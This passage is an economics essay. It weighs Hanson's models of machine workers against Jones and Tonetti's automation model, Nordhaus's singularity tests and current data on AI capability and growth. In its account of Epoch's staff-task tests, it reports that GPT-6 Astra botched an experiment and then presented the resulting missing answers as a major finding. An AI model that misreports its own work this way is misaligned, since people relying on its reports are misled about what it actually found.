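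This record fits Hanson's first model fairly well, since ordinary computers have a constant share in that model. It is harder to reconcile with the model in which computers take over a range of jobs. In that model, each new job adds to the computers' share and cheaper hardware never reduces it, so the share should have risen.

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. A review they cite puts the elasticity between capital and labor at about 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. They treat such estimates as upper limits for σ because firms facing higher wages can also shift tasks to machines, which makes capital and labor look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are.

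*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* likewise finds that treating machines as perfect substitutes for labor requires an elasticity far above existing estimates. But those estimates come from economies in which no machine could do every task, so they don't rule out Hanson's equation L = H + U for future machines. A machine can be a perfect substitute for people in one task while the economy still needs people for the others.

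### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti build their model on exactly this combination. Each task uses capital and labor that simply add up,

$$Y_i = \psi_{ki} K_i + \psi_{\ell i} L_i$$

where ψ is the productivity of machines or people at that task. As in Hanson's range of jobs, machines take over a task when they become the cheaper way to do it, but the elasticity between tasks is 0.3 instead of one.

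They use the model to explain total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labor do not account for. Its growth is

$$\ln' Z + \ln'\psi_\ell + s_K\,(\ln'\psi_k - \ln'\psi_\ell)$$

where Z covers other improvements, such as better quality, and s_K is capital's share of income. The productivity terms are averages over the tasks that people or machines do. Moving a task from a person to a machine adds nothing at that moment, because the two cost the same at the border. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps getting better faster than the person would have.

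To apply the equation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines had taken over. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated, decade by decade. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business as a whole rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. This implies that machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

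As people leave automated tasks, they concentrate on fewer remaining ones, which raises their measured productivity. At an elasticity of 0.3, this effect adds 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 percent a year. Measured labor productivity, adjusted for labor's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year, so almost none of the growth came from people getting better at their tasks or from other improvements. Machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

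If automation had stopped in 1950 while the existing machines kept improving, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87 percent lower. The improvements would have added less and less, because the tasks people still did would have limited output. By 2023 capital's share of income would have been close to zero instead of 42 percent.

These estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation was half the estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The method also assumes that machines tend to take over the tasks with the highest labor costs. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

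### What unlimited AI would add today

Jones and Tonetti illustrate the weak-links argument with two extreme cases before simulating the future. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, so even infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 percent at an elasticity of substitution of one half, and by less at 0.3. They assume that thinking work done at a computer accounts for one third of output, which is half of what labor earns. If AI did all of this work with infinite productivity, output would rise by about 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 (the paper prints 18).

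Both figures hold the work in all other tasks constant, so they omit the gain from moving the people and equipment that AI replaces into those tasks. If these resources were equally useful there, the exponent in the formula would be 1/(1 − σ) instead of σ/(1 − σ), and automating the thinking work would raise output by about 78 percent. Retraining analysts as electricians would take time, so the actual gain probably lies between the estimates with and without this movement. Even the larger estimate is a one-time gain and far from infinite.

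The simulations do let people move to the remaining tasks.

### The simulated future

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, part of output pays for research, and the resulting ideas make both machines and people more productive. As machines take over more tasks, output rises, leaving more to spend on research. One simulation continues the pace seen in private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry.

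| | Like past business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in productivity growth | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Growth of nearly 10 percent a year would be extraordinary by past standards, but output would still take about seven years to double, compared with 18 months in Hanson's baseline.

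The long-run outcome depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth speeds up without limit. If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, growth settles at 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve, and labor receives nearly all income. If the human tasks shrink toward zero but never reach it, capital's share of income settles at about 36 percent. At the slower speed, the three cases look the same for the next 75 years.

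Permanent human tasks therefore give workers a much larger share of income here than in Hanson's variation, where they preserve only 5 percent, but they also slow growth much more. Both differences follow from the elasticity of substitution. Suppose human-only jobs start with 5 percent of income and machines raise the output of all other jobs 100-fold. Under Cobb-Douglas, where the elasticity is one, total output rises 79-fold and the human share stays at 5 percent. At an elasticity of one half, total output rises only 17-fold, but the human share reaches 84 percent.

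Weak links do not guarantee labor a rising share of income, because machines may keep taking over new tasks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve with the data they collect, and their productivity at the next task to be automated keeps pace with their productivity at the others. Automation then spreads fast enough to raise capital's share even when tasks are complements.

### How close the slow case is to runaway growth

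Whether growth settles or keeps accelerating depends on how strongly ideas feed back into more ideas. Jones and Tonetti measure this with Φ. When some human tasks always remain but shrink toward zero,

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{3}\left(0.5 + 0.57 \times 4.13\right) \approx 0.95$$

In the slow case, Φ is 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13), or about 0.95. The one third is the return to research, and 0.57 is capital's long-run income divided by labor's. A 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas raises human productivity by 0.5 percent and machine productivity by 4.13 percent. When Φ is below one, growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth, so the slow case eventually reaches 19 percent a year if n is 1 percent. When Φ is above one, growth has no steady rate, as in the computer-industry case, where Φ is 2.06.

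A return to research of 0.35 instead of 0.33 would raise Φ above one in the slow case. The result is also sensitive to the parameters of the machine productivity curve. The paper gives 3.46 for the parameter that controls how quickly productivity falls off toward the last tasks and 3.93 for another parameter of the same curve, but the published results fit only if these two values are swapped. With the values as printed, Φ would be 1.13.

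Crossing the line would not make growth fast right away, because the feedback, though strong, starts from slow growth. In slides from January 2026, *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5, which gave a Φ of 1.40. By a rough formula, income would then become infinite after 1/(0.40 × 0.014), or 178 years. *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of their February talk, also gives about two centuries for full automation.

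Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary. In Jones's slides from May 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent by 2040, instead of the earlier figure of nearly 10 percent.

### Is the old pace of automation a good guide?

Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023 for business as a whole and in 2017 for most of the separate industries, before AI agents could do much work. If machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, they would need 41 years to take over half of them and 79 years to reduce them from 19 percent of all tasks to 5 percent. At 20 percent a year, they would reach 5 percent in about six years.

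Past automation usually needed a new machine for each task. A combine harvester can't do a typist's job. An AI system that learns many kinds of work could take over many tasks at about the same time, and a general-purpose robot could do the same for physical work. If so, the slow disappearance of human tasks since 1950 is weak evidence about the next decade.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticizes Jones and Tonetti's model for having a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks according to a fixed pattern, when firms have strong reasons to aim research at whatever is holding them back. The model also doesn't separate AI research from other research, so AI in the model cannot improve itself faster than the rest of technology improves. The paper adds that AI may change the research process by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

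The last criticism is the strongest against the slow simulation, because Φ is so close to one. The same essay suggests adding digital workers that investors can build, since slowly growing human labor is the main drag on growth. If digital workers could do every task, the model would be close to Hanson's first one. If they could do only 95 percent, people would still limit output, and adding more digital workers would soon achieve little.

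The essay acknowledges that such changes are far easier to suggest than to model. History also supports the weak-links view. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that people are not 100 million times more productive than in the 1970s, although their computers have 100 million times as many transistors. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

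In the slides, Jones adds the example of radiologists. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because their job includes more than reading scans. Jones thinks automating three quarters of a job's tasks can raise its wage, while automating all of them lowers it. He gives Uber drivers as an example of workers whose tasks could all be automated. Self-driving cars also show how long the last tasks can take to automate, since a well-known race for them took place in 2005, more than 20 years ago.

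Weak links slowed earlier machines in these examples, but the examples can't establish whether a system that can also choose the matrix would face the same limits.

### How much of a worker AI can replace

By late 2026, AI could complete long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks in March. The uncertainty range was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few tasks that long.

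METR updated its evidence in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 12 hours to 40 takes a little over six months, so the March and November figures are consistent. Faisal also reports that models still do worse than people on work that requires judgment.

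A model with a time horizon of a week is not equivalent to an employee for that week. If it succeeded at half of all week-long tasks and nobody checked its work, it would complete four in a row only one time in 16. An employer would need either much higher reliability or a person who could spot the failures.

Epoch AI tested replacement more directly by giving models its own employees' work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to staff. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65 percent.

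The failures were often errors of judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a major finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

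Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65 percent does not mean AI is 65 percent of the way to automating a task, because the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

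In Hanson's terms, an AI model whose work a person must always correct is still an ordinary computer. Suppose an analyst needs 40 hours to write a report, and AI reduces this to 10 hours of checking and correcting. The analyst can now produce four reports a week, and may earn more if customers want them. Cutting the 10 hours to one would allow 40 reports a week, but a person would still have to check and correct them. The model becomes a machine worker for this job only when its reports need no checking or correcting, or when another machine can do that work.

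Epoch already partly automates one of its tasks, making simple charts. Hong and colleagues removed this task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try. They expect other tasks to follow as models reach the standard for each.

Epoch's staff do most of their work on computers, which makes them easier to replace than most workers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. A nurse or a building manager also deals with people and objects, and much of that work would remain even if AI met Epoch's standard on every task in the test.

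## Checking the models against economic data

Hanson gives no date for the switch to machine workers. Computers get cheaper gradually, and machine intelligence isn't invented on any particular day. Before the switch, the first model describes an economy much like today's, in which wages rise with output per person and computers earn a small, constant share of income. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore consistent with the model but is only weak evidence for it, since a model without machine workers would predict the same thing.

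Hanson's explanations of growth and wages can't be properly tested until machines do most jobs for less than people now earn. If investors could then build as many of these machines as they wanted and output still grew by only 3 percent a year, his explanation of growth would be wrong. His explanation of wages would be wrong if people in those jobs still earned far more than it cost to rent a machine that could replace them.

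### Predicted signs and current figures

The two middle columns of the table use the first model with Hanson's sample values and the interest rates calculated earlier.

| Sign and how to measure it | Before the switch | After the switch | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth: real GDP | 4.3% a year | 45% a year | US: 4.3% annual rate, third quarter of 2026; world: about 3% a year |
| Labor productivity: output per hour of human work | up 2.8% a year | up 44% a year | US: up 2.7% in 2025 |
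| Computers' share of income | 2% | 27% | US business: 3.0%, including software |
| Human labor's share of income | 25%, without education | falls toward zero | US business: 58% in 2023, with education |
| Wages in jobs that machines can do | up 2.8% a year | down 35% a year | no general figure |
| Interest rate, after inflation | 9.3% | 50% | US ten-year bonds: elevated, within the past range, July 2026 |
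| Total investment as a share of output | 25% | 70% | average of 165 countries: 24% in 2025 |
| Investment in computers as a share of output | 2% | 25% | US: 1.7% in 2024 |

The American growth rate is the official figure from BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), which reports 4.3 percent, after 2.2 percent in the second quarter. The 4.3 percent rate matches the model's rate before the switch by coincidence, and quarterly rates vary too much to show a trend. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts a rise from 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 4 percent in the second, then a fall to 0.2 percent by the end of the year. The growth that Hanson predicts would still be easy to see in quarterly data, because output would rise by 12 percent in a single quarter, which statisticians would report as an annual rate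 of 57 percent.

World growth is slower than the 4.3 percent that Hanson called familiar. The model would give 3 percent if general technology improved by about 0.4 percent a year instead of 1 percent. Growth after the switch would still be 42 percent, so the error in the initial growth rate hardly affects the prediction.

The productivity figure is an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford. Fortune (2026) reports that it is nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the past decade and that Brynjolfsson thinks AI investments are starting to pay off. He also said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of strong growth.

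The change in interest rates matters more than their level. The model has no risk, so its 9.3 percent is the return on both factories and safe loans, whereas in reality a government bond pays much less than a factory earns. In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of 12 indicators updated monthly, counted real interest rates as mild evidence of an AI-driven transformation. Another version of the tracker, which is undated, describes them in the same words but rates them neutral, so the case is borderline. Rates are still worth watching because they could rise in anticipation of the switch.

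Labor's share is the hardest row to compare, because only the official figure includes the return on education. It is easier to check how fast the share falls. In the earlier example of two years of steady growth, the human share falls from 25 percent of output to about 5 percent, and the American national accounts show no similar decline.

Investment in computers would rise from 2 to 25 percent of output. A jump in this investment would be easy to misread, because companies can build data centers for work that the machines turn out not to do. It would be stronger evidence for the models if output growth also rose.

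### Nordhaus's tests

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus drafted a set of tests for an approaching "economic singularity", which a journal published in 2021. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) defines the singularity as a sharp rise in growth after information technology and AI cross some boundary. His tests use growth of 20 percent a year as the threshold.

His model has two inputs, labor and information capital, and the capital improves quickly. Growth is

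$$g = v\left(h + \frac{sY}{K}\right) + (1-v)\,n$$

where v is capital's share of income, h the rate at which capital improves, s the saving rate and n the growth of the labor force. If capital and labor have an elasticity of substitution of one, v stays constant and growth settles at a steady rate. If the elasticity is above one, v rises toward one. Output per unit of capital, Y/K, then grows at the rate h, so growth itself keeps rising.

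Nordhaus simulated a singularity with a constant labor force, an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1.25, and capital that improves by 10 percent a year. Economic growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 percent, and it exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wage growth also accelerates, although workers' share of income approaches zero. Wage data would therefore look very different in Nordhaus's singularity than in Hanson's switch to machine workers.

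He used American data for six tests. The last column gives the July 2026 ratings from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which kept three of the tests and dropped the others.

| Test | Data | What Nordhaus found | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one? | Earlier studies and recent national data | Ambiguous: close to one | Dropped, hard to estimate regularly |
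| Is productivity growth rising? | Total factor productivity since 1890 | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Neutral |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | National accounts, 1948–2015 | Yes: by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
| Is capital rising faster and faster relative to output? | Private capital since 1960, adjusted for quality | No: the ratio has fallen slowly | Dropped, could move either way |
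| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Value of private assets, 1960–2012 | Yes, but slowly | Mild for equipment, strong for software and research |
| Do the statistics hide productivity growth? | Productivity outside information technology, to 2014 | No broad increase | Dropped, no regular data |

If computers were improving faster than official statistics recorded, the industries that use them would seem to get more output from the same inputs. In the last test, Nordhaus looked for this effect and did not find it across industries in general.

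He extended the trends for the two tests with positive results. On those trends, capital's share of income would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to reach 80 percent of all capital. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

Nordhaus also tested whether consumers shift spending toward the goods whose prices fall fastest, which would raise growth without a singularity. He compared prices and spending for 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest lost a little of their share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Phones, internet services and similar products gained share as they got cheaper, but the pattern was not consistent across products. Nordhaus's result is slightly less favorable to fast growth than the assumption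 in Hanson's models that every job keeps its share however cheap it becomes.

### Reading the new ratings

In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. Output growth and both measures of productivity were neutral. The lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation.

An indicator can be rated "strong evidence" just because an old trend continued, so the rating can't show whether anything changed when AI improved. The lab fits a trend to each indicator's history up to 2019, then simulates what would have happened if the trend had stopped in 2010. It rates an indicator strong if its latest yearly average is in the top 5 percent of the simulations, and mild if it is in the next 15 percent. Capital's share has been rising for decades, so it can earn a strong rating by continuing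 to rise at its old pace. The lab chose this method on purpose, because it treats a trend that persists as evidence. If all the trends had stopped in 2010, one would expect two or three of the 12 indicators to rate mild or strong by chance, but six did.

One indicator the lab added suits Hanson's models particularly well. It measures the share of spending on a product that ends up with the owners of capital, counting every supplier. At 100 percent, machines would be making machines without any human labor. Hanson's population of machine workers could not double every year for long if each one took a fixed number of people to build. For electronics, capital's share has been flat or has fallen slightly.

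### Which tests bear on Hanson's models

The elasticity test is also ambiguous for Hanson's model. The measured elasticity between capital and labor in his economy would be exactly one until the switch, so an elasticity close to one doesn't count against the model.

Productivity data bear on his models only if they measure output per hour of human work, which would grow by about 44 percent a year after the switch. Total factor productivity, which Nordhaus used, would keep growing by 1 percent a year if statisticians counted the machines and land correctly, because the extra growth comes from more and cheaper machines. Its growth rate might not change at any point in the transition.

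The income test applies to both economists' models, but Nordhaus's extrapolation to 2100 does not. In the first model, human labor's share of output stays constant until the switch and then collapses, so its past trend can't be used to predict when the switch will happen. In the second, the share can fall gradually at first and then faster. In Hanson's four-year example, it falls by about 3.5 percentage points a year, seven times as fast as capital's share has been rising.

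In Hanson's model, general capital falls from 5.4 years of output to one because interest rates rise, whereas Nordhaus predicted that capital would rise relative to output. The quantity of computers grows 35 percentage points a year faster than output both before and after the switch, so its growth doesn't help to detect the switch. The lab dropped the test for a similar reason, since each unit of capital should eventually produce more output.

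Information capital would become a larger part of all capital, as Nordhaus expected, but would stay far below the 80 percent at which he expects growth to take off. The calculated share of computer hardware in the value of capital rises from just under 1 percent to 24 percent. An economy could therefore double every 18 months without ever reaching Nordhaus's level. The test for hidden productivity growth helps in judging whether the other figures are reliable, but it does not test Hanson's models.

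In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson replied that Nordhaus's model was far from the only possible one but set a good standard for later work. He asked whether anyone could find a simple singularity model that fit the data better. Hanson's first model is a reasonable candidate, though it fits mainly because it predicts so little change before the switch. In an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter accepted slow productivity growth as evidence against an early singularity but objected that the tests use fairly little data, from a short period, and depend on a particular view of technological change.

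### The forecast from past growth eras

Hanson supported his result by citing a forecast that output would start to double every one to two years around 2025. The models' growth and wage equations do not depend on this forecast.

In the May 2000 revision of his growth history, Hanson fitted a series of steady-growth eras to 54 data points covering two million years. The curve he prefers has three eras (hunting, farming and industry), allows each transition to be sudden or gradual, and has eight adjustable numbers. Its average error is 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for a simpler curve in which growth speeds up continuously. The simpler curve also reaches infinite output in 2004.

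Hanson estimated the date of the next transition by assuming that output doubles a similar number of times in each era. It doubled about nine times under hunting and between seven and eight times under farming. By 2000, it had doubled more than nine times in the industrial era, so this method gave dates of 1976 and 1996, but no transition had happened. Counting only the growth of the leading sector gave 2067 and 2075. A fit with four eras gave 1963, 2032 and 2066. The sample is too small to narrow the date down to one century.

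The ancient figures are less reliable than the close fit suggests. Nobody has records of output from prehistory, so the economic historian Brad De Long inferred it from population, because most people lived close to subsistence. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced De Long's figures, which came from a single source published in 1960, with two newer population estimates: about 10,000 people in two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. Those two estimates alone imply a doubling every 222,000 years, and the fitted rate for the whole hunting era is a doubling every 224,000 years. The fitted rate therefore depends almost entirely on two uncertain estimates.

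Hanson tested the method by using only data up to 1900 to predict growth over the next century. Output rose 37-fold, and the four-era curve predicted a 35-fold rise. The curve he prefers predicted only a 22-fold rise, because it placed the full arrival of the industrial era around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than dates.

Hanson's projections have so far matched the data poorly on both the date of faster growth and the trend leading up to it. Doubling every one to two years would mean growth of 35 to 69 percent a year. World output grows by about 3 percent a year, the rate Coefficient Giving uses as the conventional projection, and doubles in about 23 years. Missing a median date does not by itself discredit the projection, because a median leaves even odds that the event comes later. The trend is a bigger problem, because Hanson's preferred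 curve has the industrial era moving toward growth of 11 percent a year, a doubling time of 6.3 years, and growth has slowed instead.

Hanson noted that, on hardware trends, computers as powerful as a human brain would also become cheap around 2025. That forecast was roughly right. By the brain estimate used earlier, the chips for one machine worker cost about $14,000 at the end of 2025. Since growth had not sped up by then, cheap hardware was evidently not enough to cause the speedup.

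### Evidence from a single occupation

People often look at single occupations for early signs that machines are replacing workers. Call centers are an obvious choice because chatbots do much the same work, but a fall in call center employment would not by itself show that machines caused it.

A fall in call-centre employment in a rich country is hard to attribute to chatbots, because companies could be moving the jobs to cheaper countries, as they did long before chatbots existed. A rise in one country is just as hard to interpret, because employment could have fallen by more elsewhere.

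Machines could also be replacing human labor while call centers still employ people. In Hanson's second model, a job that machines take over loses all its human workers. But a call center handles many kinds of calls, and machines may take over some while people still handle the rest.

Even the complete replacement of workers in one occupation would not show that wages in general were about to fall. Nordhaus gives the example of "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once and were in great demand in the nineteenth century. Mechanical calculators ended that demand, but average wages kept rising for generations because people found other work that machines could not do, as displaced workers do in Hanson's second model.

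If former call center workers earned less in their new jobs, that could also have more than one explanation. Machines might have reduced the value of the workers' skills, or the workers might have lost the benefit of their experience, as people often do when they change occupations. To distinguish replacement from reallocation, researchers would need to know how many customer requests companies handle, how many a machine resolves without human help, and what happens to pay in the jobs that former agents move into. If machines resolved more requests while pay fell both in call centers and in those other jobs, that would be much better evidence for Hanson's account than a fall in employment alone.
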